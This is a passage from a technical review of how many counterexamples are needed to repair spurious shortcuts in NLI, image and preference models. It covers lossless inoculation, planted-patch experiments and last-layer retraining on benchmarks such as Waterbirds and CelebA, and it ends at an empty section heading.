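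Chen and Tanrikulu report that the 500 ambiguous examples reduced the gap to under 1.5 points. They compare the two scores after the repair, so a fall in the SQuAD score also narrows the gap. Measured against the original SQuAD score, the ambiguous examples closed 81% of the gap and the random ones 67%. Even these figures may be too high, because the paper mentions no separate test set. Of the 1,787 examples in the challenge set, 728 contain a distractor, so a repair set of 700 examples with distractors would leave almost none for testing.

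### Choosing the model by both scores

Richardson and colleagues changed the method for picking the final model. Their challenge sets were eight "semantic fragments", collections of sentence pairs that a program generates from formal rules. Six cover elementary logic, including negation, counting and comparison. For example, if John is taller than both Gordon and Erik, Erik may or may not be taller than Gordon. The other two cover monotonicity, the effect of replacing a word with a more general or more specific one. "All dogs danced" entails "all poodles danced" but not "all mammals danced".

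They fine-tuned BERT, ESIM and decomposable attention on k examples, with k running from 50 to 3,000. For each k they made many runs with different learning rates and numbers of training steps and, for BERT, different random seeds. From these they kept the run M with the largest value of

( S_frag(M) + S_orig(M) ) / 2

where S_frag is accuracy on the fragment and S_orig is accuracy on the original benchmark. They call this lossless inoculation, although some loss remained:

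| Model | Logic fragments | Monotonicity fragments | MultiNLI after repair | Loss on MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 98.0 | 97.8 | 83.7 | 1.3 |
| ESIM | 86.4 | 96.5 | 72.0 | 5.9 |
| Decomposable attention | 71.7 | 93.5 | 66.1 | 6.7 |

These losses are averages, and they vary greatly by fragment. All the networks learned monotonicity while keeping their original accuracy, but the two older ones lost a lot of it when they learned comparisons. Decomposable attention is at an obvious disadvantage on comparisons because it cannot distinguish "John is taller than Erik" from "Erik is taller than John".

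The selection rule lowers the reported loss in original accuracy. Suppose a classifier starts at 85% on MultiNLI, and one run ends with 99% on the fragment and 76% on MultiNLI while another ends with 96% and 83%. Selecting by challenge score alone gives a loss of 9 points, while selecting by the average of the two scores gives a loss of 2. For any given set of runs, selecting by the average never increases the loss, because the run with the best challenge score can have a lower average than another run only if its original score is also lower. Selecting by the average also makes lucky runs more likely to be chosen. The 1.3-point loss for BERT is what a careful search can achieve, and an arbitrary run may lose much more. Richardson and colleagues note in a footnote that models without the best average were often prone to catastrophic forgetting.

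For the same reason, these losses are not directly comparable with those of Liu and colleagues, who chose the learning rate that gave the best score on the challenge set.

The rule also gives a point on each test equal weight, so it will accept a severe loss on one if the gain on the other is bigger. This happened in a study of negation by Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment and Negation*. They took sentences from SNLI and replaced a noun with a more general or more specific one. "The three children are not holding plants" entails that they are not holding flowers, but without "not", holding flowers entails holding plants. BERT trained on SNLI got 94.4% of the pairs without negation right but only 2.2% of the negated ones, so it almost always answered as if "not" were absent.

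Geiger and colleagues found that adding MultiNLI to the training data hardly changed the results on negated pairs, even though MultiNLI has about 18,000 pairs with a negation in both sentences and SNLI alone has just 38. They then fine-tuned on up to 1,002 negated pairs and tested on 200 pairs whose substituted nouns never appeared in the fine-tuning set. BERT's accuracy on the negated pairs rose to 90.0%, while its SNLI accuracy fell only from 90.8% to 90.5%. ESIM rose from 39.4% to 96.2% on the negated pairs, but its SNLI accuracy fell from 87.9% to 56.9%.

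That ESIM model won under the averaging rule despite losing 31 points on ordinary data, because its average rose from about 64% to 77%. One possible cause of the drop is that the negated pairs carry only the labels "entailment" and "neutral". A third of SNLI pairs are contradictions, so a model that stopped predicting that label but was otherwise unchanged would lose about 29 points. Geiger and colleagues don't break the errors down by label, so this remains a guess. They also selected the models by their scores on the test data, which makes both scores a little too high.

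To test whether BERT had learned that negation reverses entailment, they took a vector that BERT computes for the substituted word in one example and inserted it while BERT processed another. If the vector encodes which of the two nouns is more general, the answer should change in a predictable way. After about seven million such swaps, they found groups of 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples within which every swap had the predicted effect. These groups are much larger than chance would produce, but they cover a small part of the 2,678 examples in the full dataset.

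### Curves from 2025

Two newer curves also come from ELECTRA-small, a model with 14 million weights. Petrov (2025), in *From Superficial Patterns to Semantic Understanding*, trained it on SNLI and tested it on a contrast set, made of existing examples with small edits that change the correct label. A program generated 14,363 of these, and Petrov used 20% (about 2,870) for repair and the rest for testing. Accuracy on the contrast set rose from 74.9% to 90.7%, while accuracy on SNLI fell from 89.8% to 89.3%. Most of the improvement came from the first 1,500 examples.

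Petrov measured the curve at intervals during training, whereas Liu and colleagues trained a separate model for each number of examples. Each later point on Petrov's curve therefore reflects more training steps as well as more examples, and their effects cannot be separated. Petrov also read 20 of the model's mistakes from before the repair and 20 from after it. The number attributed to word overlap fell from seven (35%) to two (10%), but these samples are small.

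Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, extended the range to about 29,000 examples with the same network and original dataset. Román Jaimes first searched SNLI hypotheses for two-word phrases that predict the label. "Nobody is", for instance, occurs 1,784 times, always in a contradiction. A large language model then rewrote the premise so that the same hypothesis got a different label, and two language models checked the result. The full repair set has 14,631 original pairs and as many rewritten ones. Each hypothesis appears in it with two different labels, so the phrase no longer predicts the label.

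The main measure is consistency, the percentage of cases in which the classifier labels both the original pair and its rewritten version correctly. As the repair set grew, consistency rose from 63.5% to 81.0%, quickly at first and then ever more slowly. Accuracy on SNLI fell steadily from 89.4% to 84.1%, so the later examples kept lowering it while improving consistency only a little.

Accuracy over all the contrast examples rose from 81.6% before the repair to 90.4% after it. Together with the consistency scores, this implies that the classifier got exactly one of the two versions right in about 36% of cases before the repair and 19% after it, and that it hardly ever got both wrong. We would expect this pattern if the classifier often gave the same answer to both versions because it relied too little on the premise. The repair seems to have halved this problem.

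Román Jaimes then mixed the repair set with an equal number of SNLI examples, drawn afresh in each epoch. Consistency again reached 81.0%, but SNLI accuracy fell only to 88.4%, and it stayed near that level for every size of repair set. If mixing reduced reliance on the shortcut as much as training on the repair set alone, then that reduction required losing at most about 1 of the 5.3 points lost without mixing. It may not have done so if the network can distinguish machine-written premises from ordinary ones. Other ways to limit the loss include elastic weight consolidation, which penalizes changes to the weights that mattered most for the original task.

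The remaining 4.3 points may not all be forgetting in the strict sense. Neutral pairs make up a third of SNLI but only a sixth of the repair set, so fine-tuning may have taught the classifier to predict neutral less often. The repair set's labels may also follow a different convention from SNLI's. The language models that checked the rewritten pairs were instructed to assume that anything the premise leaves out is absent from the scene. Under that assumption, a hypothesis that mentions an extra person is a contradiction, but SNLI's annotators might have labelled it neutral. Training on more of these pairs would strengthen both effects.

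The same trade-off appears with larger repair sets. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) reports experiments that used 10,000 to 200,000 examples to improve how networks represent negation. Even 10,000 examples clearly improved negation scores. Larger sets improved them further but reduced general ability, and the best compromise was about 150,000 examples.

These experiments increase the number of repair examples. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) instead varies the proportion of shortcut examples in the fine-tuning data by replacing some of them with ordinary ones. It tests two models that answer questions about images, Llama 3.2 11B Vision and Qwen2.5-VL 7B. As the proportion rose from zero to 100%, both models did better on kinds of shortcut that were missing from the fine-tuning data and worse on ordinary questions. The loss of accuracy on ordinary questions therefore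 depends on the rest of the fine-tuning data as well as on the number of difficult examples, which agrees with the mixing result.

### Where the gains flatten and why

The gains come fastest when the challenge examples are all alike. Models need about 100 examples to learn a fixed phrase at the end of the hypothesis. Petrov's program makes several kinds of edit, and gains slow after about 1,500 examples. The premises in Román Jaimes's study, which a language model generated, vary more, and improvement continues well into the thousands. These studies also differ in network, training method and measure of success, so the ordering is suggestive at most.

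Redundancy would explain this, because once a network has learned to disregard "and false is not true", another hundred sentences with the same ending add nothing new. Geiger and colleagues' 1,002 training pairs are built around only 27 specific nouns, and 198 of the pairs use the same one. Adding pairs with new nouns would probably help more than adding pairs that reuse these.

Accuracy sometimes stops rising with more examples because little room for improvement remains. Petrov's classifier ended up slightly more accurate on the contrast set than it had been on SNLI, and many of its remaining mistakes were on ambiguous sentences, where even a perfect reader might disagree with the label. Decomposable attention levelled off on comparisons because its design discards word order, which no number of examples can teach it to use.

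The training procedure can also change the shape of the curve. Román Jaimes fine-tuned for three epochs with 128 examples per update and a learning rate 50 times smaller than in the original training. With 1,500 examples, this produces about 35 small updates to the weights, compared with almost 690 for the full set. Some of the apparent benefit of more data may therefore come from more training, and training for longer on a small set might achieve some of it. Liu and colleagues did not fix the number of epochs, but they chose when to stop based on accuracy on MultiNLI, which could end a run before the network had learned all it could from the challenge examples.

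A plateau may also mean that the network has learned a new shortcut and that the repair set can't improve it further. It will then score consistently high on similar examples, and only a different test will reveal the problem, as the shuffled passages did for Adversarial SQuAD.

Current language models can fail in the same way. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked eight models questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" after checking that they could answer the version without "not". Depending on the model, 37% to 71% of the answers stayed the same. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated its original answer in about 40% of cases and GPT-5.6 Luna in 52%.

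Yoon and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, on negated factual questions. They did not report results for different numbers of examples, but their experiment shows that a high score can be misleading. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model changed its answer in 97% of cases, up from 58%, and lost only about 1 point on general tests. But it had largely settled on one stock reply for each type of question. The most frequent reply made up about 92% of answers within a type, compared with 9% before. When the stock reply was the answer that the question ruled out, the model avoided it only 19% of the time, down from 34% before fine-tuning. Yoon and colleagues got a similar overall improvement without this side effect by training the model to strengthen its own shift away from the original answer, without prescribing a replacement.

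## Experiments with a deliberately planted shortcut

A network that improves after training on natural counterexamples may have stopped using the shortcut, benefited from the extra training or learned a new shortcut from the repair set. Researchers can separate these causes by planting the shortcut themselves, for example by putting a small mark on every training image of one class. They then know what the cue is and that it has no real connection to the label, and they can add it to or remove it from any image without changing anything else. This allows a matched control, in which one copy of the network trains on counterexamples and another trains on the same images and labels without the cue. Any consistent difference between the two copies must come from the cue.

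### A patch on automobiles

Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Stable but Wrong*, used this design with CIFAR-10, whose ten classes include automobiles. They trained ResNet-18, an image network, for 30 epochs on unaltered images, then continued training with a 4 × 4 patch in the lower right corner of every automobile image. The patch covered 16 of the image's 1,024 pixels, and all labels stayed correct.

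The network came to depend on the patch. Without it, the network recognised only 48.3% of the automobiles in the test set. Zhang and colleagues also classified 9,000 test images from the other nine classes with and without the patch. Shortcut sensitivity, the share of these images whose predicted class changed, averaged 0.335, compared with 0.012 before the training with patches.

The repair consisted of further training on 10, 50 or 200 images. About half showed other classes with the patch added, and the rest were automobiles without it. The matched control used the same images but left the patch off the other classes, and a second control used ordinary images drawn at random. Every version ran for five epochs, replayed 5,000 other images per epoch and penalised changes to the network's outputs. The middle three columns show how far sensitivity fell from 0.335.

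| Repair images | Counterexamples | Same images, no patch | Random images | Sensitivity left after counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.137 | 0.088 | 0.084 | 0.198 |
| 50 | 0.234 | 0.087 | 0.092 | 0.101 |
| 200 | 0.277 | 0.078 | 0.081 | 0.058 |

Zhang and colleagues chose 50 images in advance as their main comparison. At that size, the reduction was 0.234 with the counterexamples and 0.087 with the control, so more than a third of the apparent repair would have happened without any patched images. The counterexamples did better than the control for all five random seeds, by 0.146 on average (95% confidence interval 0.120 to 0.177).

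The reduction in the control hardly depends on the number of images, and random images produce about the same reduction. It therefore probably comes from the replayed images and the penalty, which every version shares. With only 10 repair images, this shared effect makes up nearly two-thirds of the total reduction. Without a control, all of it would have seemed to come from the counterexamples.

Larger repair sets help more, but the gain per added image falls sharply. Sensitivity was still 0.186 above its original value after fine-tuning on 10 images, 0.089 above after 50 and 0.046 above after 200, so each four- or fivefold increase in the repair set roughly halved the excess. If that pattern continued, halving it again would take about 800 images in total, though three sizes are too few to establish a trend.

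Accuracy on unmarked automobiles rose from 48.3% to 80.5% after training on the 50 images. This is weaker evidence than the fall in sensitivity, because Zhang and colleagues give no matching figure for the controls. It is also unclear from their paper whether the replayed automobiles carried the patch. If they had no patch, each epoch contained about 500 unmarked automobiles, and the 25 or so in the repair set may have contributed little to the recovery.

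To check for damage, Zhang and colleagues applied the same updates to the network as it was before training with patches. Its overall test accuracy never fell by more than 1 point. But that network had not learned the shortcut, so the test does not measure how much in-distribution accuracy is lost in the real repair. Zhang and colleagues do not report the repaired network's loss of accuracy on data where automobiles still carry the patch, which would measure this.

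### Two kinds of counterexample

The repair set in this experiment combined patched images of other classes with unpatched automobiles. Jha, Lovering and Pavlick (2020) tested these two kinds of counterexample separately in *When does data augmentation help generalization in NLP?* A network had to answer yes if a sequence of five numbers contained a certain pattern, such as the same number twice in a row, and no otherwise. The pattern was the core feature, and the shortcut was the number 2 anywhere in the sequence.

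Of the 200,000 initial training examples, half had both the pattern and a 2, and half had neither. Jha and colleagues added between 10 and 100,000 counterexamples and trained a small network from scratch on the combined set. The numbers that formed the pattern in the test sequences never formed it in training, so memorising particular pairs could not help.

Cue-only counterexamples have a 2 but no pattern, and core-only counterexamples have the pattern but no 2. Adding cue-only examples stopped the network from answering yes to a 2 alone, but the network usually still missed the pattern when there was no 2. Adding core-only examples taught it to recognise the pattern without a 2, but if the pattern was hard to detect, the network still tended to answer yes to a 2 alone.

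Both results make sense because each set of additions leaves a rule that uses the pattern and still fits every training example. That rule is "pattern and 2" after cue-only additions and "pattern or 2" after core-only additions. Ruling out both requires both kinds of counterexample, which is a reason to include unpatched automobiles as well as patched images of other things.

In practice, core-only examples are often the harder kind to make. A template can produce any number of sentence pairs with high word overlap and no entailment, but entailed pairs with little overlap usually need a human writer. Writing an example free of every shortcut is harder still. Jha and colleagues simulated this difficulty with up to three cues. Each core-only example lacked one cue but could contain the others. For a given number of counterexamples, the network missed more cue-free patterns when there were more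 cues, even though it rarely output yes for cues alone. When every core-only example lacked all the cues, the number of cues made no difference.

These errors fit a rule that requires the pattern and at least one of the cues. An example missing one cue still satisfies this rule if it contains another. If each remaining cue appears half the time, only half the core-only examples contradict the rule when there are two cues, and a quarter when there are three. The network would then need two or four times as many core-only examples to get the same evidence against the rule.

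### The difficulty of the core feature

Jha and colleagues used five patterns and ranked them by how slowly the network learned to detect each one when trained only on that task. The easiest was the presence of the number 1, for which 10 counterexamples, split evenly between the two kinds, brought the error close to zero. For the two hardest patterns, an adjacent repeat and a later repeat of the first number, 10 counterexamples barely reduced the error. It reached zero only with about 100,000 counterexamples, a third of the training data.

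The theoretical switching point, where the core feature becomes a more accurate guide than the shortcut, cannot explain this range. The core feature here is the pattern, which determines the answer perfectly, so a single counterexample to the shortcut makes the pattern the more accurate cue. Any further examples are needed because the model has not learned the pattern or how it relates to the answer.

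The same reasoning helps explain why, when Jha and colleagues varied the initial training set from 100,000 to 10 million examples, the error depended mostly on the number of counterexamples rather than their share of the data. However, fewer than 50,000 counterexamples had less effect when the training set had 10 million examples, and dilution mattered more for the harder patterns. The share should also matter more when the core feature is imperfect, as in the waterbird calculation.

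Jha and colleagues' network had no pretraining, so it had to learn the pattern and its importance together. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (*Learning Which Features Matter*, 2020) ran a similar experiment in English with pretrained networks. They built 20 tasks by pairing four grammatical features with five surface cues. In one task, the label depended on whether the main verb ended in "-ing", but in the training data the label also matched whether the sentence contained "the". They replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training sentences with counterexamples, some with the grammatical feature but not the surface cue and some with the cue but not the feature. They then tested the networks on sentences from different templates.

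They compared versions of RoBERTa that differed in how much text they had seen in pretraining:

| Words of pretraining text | Share of counterexamples at which grammar began to win |
|---|---|
| 1 million | Never fully, even at 1% |
| 10 million and 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | Often without any |

With training sets of 10,000 sentences, these percentages are 10, 30 and 100 examples. In one task, the label depended on whether the sentence had an irregular past-tense verb, and the surface cue was capital letters at the start of words. The network pretrained on the most text needed 10 counterexamples to adopt the grammatical rule, while those pretrained on 100 million or 1 billion words needed 100.

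Most of the networks, including many with little pretraining, could detect the grammatical features well when no competing cue was present. More pretraining text mainly changed which feature they relied on. Even without counterexamples, most networks did not rely on sentence length, but they relied on capitalisation much more strongly than on grammar. The number of counterexamples that is more than enough to repair one shortcut can therefore be too small to repair another in the same network.

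In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) combined these factors in a more general hypothesis that a model's use of a feature depends on how easily the feature can be extracted from the pretrained network and how much evidence for it the fine-tuning data contain. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extends this idea to fine-tuning with reinforcement learning.

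More counterexamples do not always help a network learn a core feature that is hard to learn. In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) trained small transformers from scratch to classify the sum of five integers as odd or even. The shortcut was whether the largest integer was odd or even. When the shortcut was right in half the examples, none of the networks with two layers and two attention heads learned the true rule, but 77% did when it was right in 90%. For networks with one layer and one head, the share that learned the rule fell from 33% to zero as the shortcut became more reliable.

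At 50%, the larger networks failed to learn the rule for the sum. They were not following the shortcut, which carries no information about the answer at that rate. Chou and Hoang suggest that when the shortcut works for most examples, the network soon fits those and they stop influencing its weights, so the counterexamples determine how the weights change from then on. Their measurements are consistent with this explanation but do not establish it. They counted a run as successful if it ever reached perfect accuracy on counterexamples. With a stronger penalty on large weights, 21 of 30 runs met that standard, but 15 of those later relapsed.

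### Choosing informative examples

Counterexamples that take the same effort to make can differ greatly in how much they help. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, studied this in preference models, which learn from pairs of responses to predict which one people would prefer. These models may learn to favour a superficial property, such as length, that is correlated with good responses. To repair this, Moya and colleagues add ties, pairs of equally good responses that differ only in the superficial property, and label one of the two "preferred" at random. Unlike a counterexample, a tie has no right answer, so on average ties do not teach the model the reverse of the shortcut.

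The model's margin m on a tie is the difference between the scores it gives the two responses. Averaged over both outcomes of the coin flip, the training loss is

ℓ(m) = −½ [ log σ(m) + log σ(−m) ]

where σ is the logistic function, which turns a score difference into a probability. The loss is lowest at m = 0, and training pulls the margin towards zero with strength ½ tanh(|m|/2). A model that already scores the two responses equally learns nothing from the tie. A large margin gives a stronger pull and also suggests that the responses differ in properties on which the model relies heavily. For a linear model with normally distributed differences, Moya and colleagues proved that the expected reduction in reliance is proportional to

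m · tanh(m/2)

A tie with a margin of 2 should therefore help about 76 times as much as one with a margin of 0.2. The formula gives the average effect of small changes, and some individual ties increase the reliance. Developers can score every candidate with the existing model and train on those with the largest absolute margins.

Moya and colleagues tested this on simulated data with 1,000 ordinary comparisons and a pool of 500 ties. When they reversed the shortcut in the test data, 100 selected ties gave the same accuracy as about 300 random ones. They also tested on data where the shortcut carried no information, so that a model couldn't score well just by learning the shortcut in reverse. Accuracy there was 71.0% without ties, 77.1% with 100 random ties, 80.2% with 100 selected ties and 81.1% with all 500. The 100 selected ties thus gave about 91% of the improvement from the full pool.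 In-distribution accuracy fell from 86.0% without ties to 84.2% with the full pool.

They then fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on two text tasks. In one, the model chose the better of two hotels, and seven irrelevant details, such as the building's age, usually tracked quality. In the other, it chose between a safe and an unsafe response, and the safe one usually contained more blue diamond emojis. When the shortcut was reversed, the model reached 92.1% accuracy on the hotel task with 500 selected ties, compared with 74.6% with 500 random ones. On the emoji task, it reached 68.4% and 59.3%, respectively.

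Fine-tuning on all 2,000 ties lowered in-distribution accuracy from 96.1% to 92.6% on the emoji task but barely changed it on the hotel task (97.8% to 97.9%). When the shortcut was uninformative, the repaired model got 95.8% of hotel pairs right but only 84.0% of safety pairs. The emojis had probably helped the model choose correctly when it misjudged safety, whereas price, distance and star rating were almost enough to choose a hotel.

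Random selection can also miss an error completely. In a second experiment by Zhang and colleagues, a model had to predict the value of points in a five-dimensional space from 332 observations. In the 19 runs they analysed, it wrongly ranked a broad region above a better but narrower one. Adding up to ten random observations corrected none of the runs, whereas adding one observation near the narrower region corrected 13 and adding five corrected all 19. Predictions elsewhere did not show a matching improvement, and the experimenters had to know where the error was. To select by margin, a developer only needs to know which property is irrelevant and be able to change it, because the model's own scores then rank the candidates. Chen and Tanrikulu also used a trained model's behaviour to select their ambiguous examples, which beat a larger random set on Adversarial SQuAD.

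### Merging or further training

Fifty images removed most of the sensitivity to the patch, while Jha and colleagues needed tens of thousands of counterexamples for the harder patterns. Part of the difference is that Jha and colleagues were looking for an error near zero, whereas the 50 images left a sensitivity of 0.101. The 50 images were also much less diluted, since they made up about 1% of each epoch. In a merged set of 200,000, they would make up 0.025%.

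The starting point probably matters more. The image network had learned to recognise automobiles before it was trained on images with the patch, and the repair continued from its existing weights. Jha and colleagues trained from random weights on data in which the shortcut already explained nearly every answer, so learning a difficult pattern would have improved the network's fit very little. When the pattern was easy, 10 merged counterexamples were enough. The pretrained RoBERTa also needed only 10 on one task, so merging can work with very few examples if the network can easily extract the core feature.

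To isolate the effect of the starting point, Moya and colleagues took the original Llama model and a copy already trained on ordinary comparisons, and trained each on the same mix of those comparisons and selected ties. The table gives accuracy with the shortcut reversed.

| Task | Ties | Afresh | From the trained copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 100 | 55.9% | 67.3% |
| Hotels | 2,000 | 95.3% | 80.2% |
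| Emojis | 100 | 50.3% | 61.3% |
| Emojis | 2,000 | 75.5% | 66.8% |

Further training worked better than training afresh with few ties and worse with many. Some of its lead with few ties may reflect more practice, since that model saw the ordinary comparisons in two rounds of training. With many ties, the weights from the first round may have hindered learning. On emojis, further training repaired less but kept in-distribution accuracy at 96.4%, compared with 92.6% for training afresh. The starting point made no difference in the linear model, where training always reaches the same solution, and very little in a small neural network that Moya and colleagues trained for much longer.

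Moya and colleagues also took pairs that differed only in the shortcut and averaged the square of the model's margin on them. On hotels, this average was 27.4 before the repair. With 2,000 ties, it fell to 0.48 after training afresh but rose to 32.8 after further training, even though accuracy had improved. The better accuracy alone therefore does not show that the model had stopped responding to the shortcut. The rise does not prove that the shortcut decided more answers either, because doubling all of a model's margins would quadruple the average without changing any choice. Zhang and colleagues' measure avoids this problem of scale because it counts changed predictions.

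### How natural shortcuts differ

An experimenter can delete an emoji and recover the original text exactly, but natural cues are rarely so easy to separate from the rest of the input. Moving a bird from a lake to a forest may also change the lighting and the outline of its legs, and shortening a response may remove useful information. The matched control then differs from the counterexamples in more than the shortcut. Moya and colleagues note that applying their method to natural preferences would require checking that the edit doesn't change the quality of the response.

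Experimenters also choose how serious the failure is. Zhang and colleagues made their patch strong enough to raise sensitivity by at least 0.30 in trial runs; a patch half as strong raised it by only 0.127. Every automobile carried the patch during that stage, whereas natural datasets usually contain some exceptions, as MultiNLI does for word overlap. The number of images needed to repair a planted shortcut is therefore a poor estimate of the number needed for a natural one, which may be weaker but hard to separate from several others.

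Researchers who plant a cue also don't have to find it, and Zhang and colleagues say their experiments offer no general method for discovering unknown errors. Their test used the same patch in the same corner as their repair set, so the network may have learned only to ignore that one mark, as with the fixed phrases in the stress tests.

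## Benchmark evidence from retraining only the last layer

Retraining only the last layer leaves a network's features unchanged, so if it raises accuracy on counterexamples, the features must already have contained the information needed to classify them. Most of the evidence comes from four benchmarks, Waterbirds, MultiNLI, CelebA and CivilComments. In MultiNLI, the shortcut in these experiments is a negation word in the hypothesis. In CelebA, the task is to tell whether the celebrity in a photograph is blond. The shortcut is gender, since only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. In CivilComments, the task is to tell whether an online comment is toxic. The shortcut is any mention of a demographic identity, such as a race or religion, because such mentions are more common in the toxic comments.

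### Deep feature reweighting

Kirichenko and colleagues call their version of last-layer retraining deep feature reweighting. It has five steps:

1. Train the network on all the training data in the usual way, ignoring the groups.
2. Freeze every layer except the last. Run a set of new, labelled examples through the network, record the features of each one, and rescale every feature to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
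3. Build a repair set with equal numbers from each group, by keeping every example of the smallest group and drawing the same number at random from each of the others.
4. Discard the old last layer and fit a logistic regression to the features of the repair set.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times with different random draws, and average the ten sets of weights.

With two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, the logistic regression finds the weights w and constant b that minimise

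Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w·zᵢ + b))) + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|

where zᵢ is the list of features for example i. The first sum is small when the classifier gives the correct labels a high probability. The second sum is a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful features to exactly zero, and λ sets its strength. Kirichenko and colleagues fitted the classifier on half of the validation data, chose the λ with the best worst-group accuracy on the other half, and then refitted on all of it.

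The penalty matters because the image network, ResNet-50, has 2,048 features, while the Waterbirds repair set has only about 500 examples. After the repair, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 92.9% with the penalty and 87.7% without it. Averaging also helps, because it lets more of the majority examples contribute while keeping the groups balanced. Since the classifier is linear, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the ten classifiers' scores. On CelebA, a single fit reached about 85% and the average of three reached 88.6%.

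### Evidence that the core features are already there

Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on versions of Waterbirds, then tested them on ordinary test images and on the same birds against plain grey. The network trained on the usual data had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on the ordinary images and 93.7% on the grey ones. A network trained without counterexamples scored 38.4% and 94%. On the grey images, both came close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on birds against grey. Both could therefore recognise the birds, but misleading backgrounds outweighed that information in the ordinary images.

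The same thing happened when the task was to classify the background and the bird was the shortcut. Worst-group accuracy was 77.4% with the birds present and 93.1% without them, so the failure does not come from a general preference for backgrounds. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a network's score for a whole image was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. A new last layer can easily correct a network that adds the two cues.

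However, Waterbirds is weaker evidence than it looks, because the networks had already learned to recognise many kinds of bird from ImageNet. Last-layer retraining gave 88.7% worst-group accuracy using features from an ImageNet network that had never trained on Waterbirds. Without ImageNet pretraining, the repair raised worst-group accuracy only from 6.9% to 53.9%. CelebA is more convincing. A network without pretraining went from 39.8% to 85.0%, while ImageNet features alone gave 73.1%, so the network must have learned much about hair colour from the biased training data. It learned this even without counterexamples. When Kirichenko and colleagues removed all the blond men from the initial training data, the repair raised worst-group accuracy from 21.7% to 89.0%.

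A second experiment used a harder core feature and no pretraining. In the Dominoes datasets, the top half of each image is a handwritten 0 or 1. The bottom half, which determines the label, is a handwritten 7 or 9, a coat or dress, or a car or truck. When the top half agreed with the label in every training image, the network relied completely on the top half and had a worst-group accuracy of 0%. Kirichenko and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the network's features on a balanced set to see whether those features contained information about the bottom half. Accuracy was high for digits (99%) and clothes but not for vehicles. When the top half agreed with the label in 95% or 99% of the training images, accuracy was high for all three.

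As a control, Kirichenko and colleagues trained another network on the top digits alone and fitted a new last layer to its features in the same way. Its accuracy was 92.5% for digits, 92.1% for clothes and 61.4% for vehicles, even though it had never trained on the bottom images, because features learned for one visual task carry some information about others. At 100% agreement, the original network did clearly better than this control only on digits, so only the digit result shows that it had learned the core feature. At 95% and 99%, it beat the control on all three. A few counterexamples in the original training data may therefore determine whether a later repair can work.

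### Gains and costs

The accuracies in the table are percentages from Kirichenko and colleagues. The size of each repair set is the number of validation examples in the smallest group times the number of groups, based on the group sizes listed in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2023).

| Benchmark | Repair set | Worst group | Weighted mean | Share of gap closed | Cost in points |
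|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 532 | 74.9 → 92.9 | 98.1 → 94.2 | 78% | 3.9 |
| CelebA | 728 | 46.9 → 88.3 | 95.3 → 91.3 | 86% | 4.0 |
| MultiNLI | 3,678 | 65.9 → 74.7 | 82.8 → 82.1 | 52% | 0.7 |
| CivilComments | 8,444 | 55.6 → 70.1 | 92.1 → 87.2 | 40% | 4.9 |

These sizes are for a single draw. The majority examples change from draw to draw, so the ten draws together use roughly 1,170 different images on Waterbirds and 4,900 on CelebA. Finding the counterexamples takes even more labelling, since someone has to go through 19,867 CelebA validation images to identify the 182 blond men.

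The CivilComments result depends heavily on the experimental setup. LaBonte and colleagues reached 81.8% with their own implementation, compared with 70.1% in the table. They merged all the identities into one category, which gives four groups. Kirichenko and colleagues describe 16 overlapping groups, and the lowest accuracy among 16 groups is likely to be lower than the lowest among four.

On Waterbirds, networks that start with lower worst-group accuracy tend to improve more, so the repair brings them all to similar levels. Kirichenko and colleagues varied the settings of the initial training and got networks with worst-group accuracies from 24.1% to 76.5%. After the repair, all of them were between 88.0% and 93.1%.

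The mean in the table weights groups by their training-set shares, as Sagawa and colleagues do, so its fall measures the loss of in-distribution accuracy. An unweighted average over the Waterbirds test set can rise even when in-distribution accuracy falls. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, repeated the experiment and reported each group separately. Accuracy rose from 72.9% to 92.6% for waterbirds on land and fell from 99.6% to 95.6% for landbirds on land. The unweighted average rose from 91.2% to 93.5%, while the average weighted by training shares fell from 98.1% to 95.3%. The two differ because landbirds on land make up 73% of the training set but only 39% of the test set.

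Some of the loss in accuracy comes from balancing the classes rather than from correcting the shortcut. Toxic comments are 11% of the CivilComments training data but half of the repair set, so the new last layer predicts "toxic" too often on the original data. In LaBonte and colleagues' results, ordinary training gave an average accuracy of 92.0%. Retraining the last layer on equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments, but with unbalanced identity mentions, gave 87.1%, and balancing all four groups gave 87.5%. Balancing the classes therefore accounts for the whole loss. On CelebA, where 15% of the people in the training data are blond, it accounts for a little under half of the loss (the corresponding accuracies are 94.4%, 93.6% and 92.6%). MultiNLI already has equal numbers of each label, and it loses by far the least accuracy of the four datasets.

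Forgetting can play only a small part, because frozen features cannot be overwritten and the repair replaces nothing but the old last layer.

Developers can sometimes get most of the benefit with a smaller loss of in-distribution accuracy. On Waterbirds, Kirichenko and colleagues also tried a balanced repair set drawn from the original training data, which has only 56 images of waterbirds on land and so limits the set to 224 images. They also tuned the relative weight of the two classes. Worst-group accuracy rose 15.3 points to 90.2%, while the weighted mean fell 1.1 points to 97.0%. The larger repair set raised worst-group accuracy by a further 2.7 points but lowered the mean by another 2.8. On CelebA, however, a repair set from the training data was worse on both measures (80.7% and 90.6%).

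### How much the size of the repair set matters

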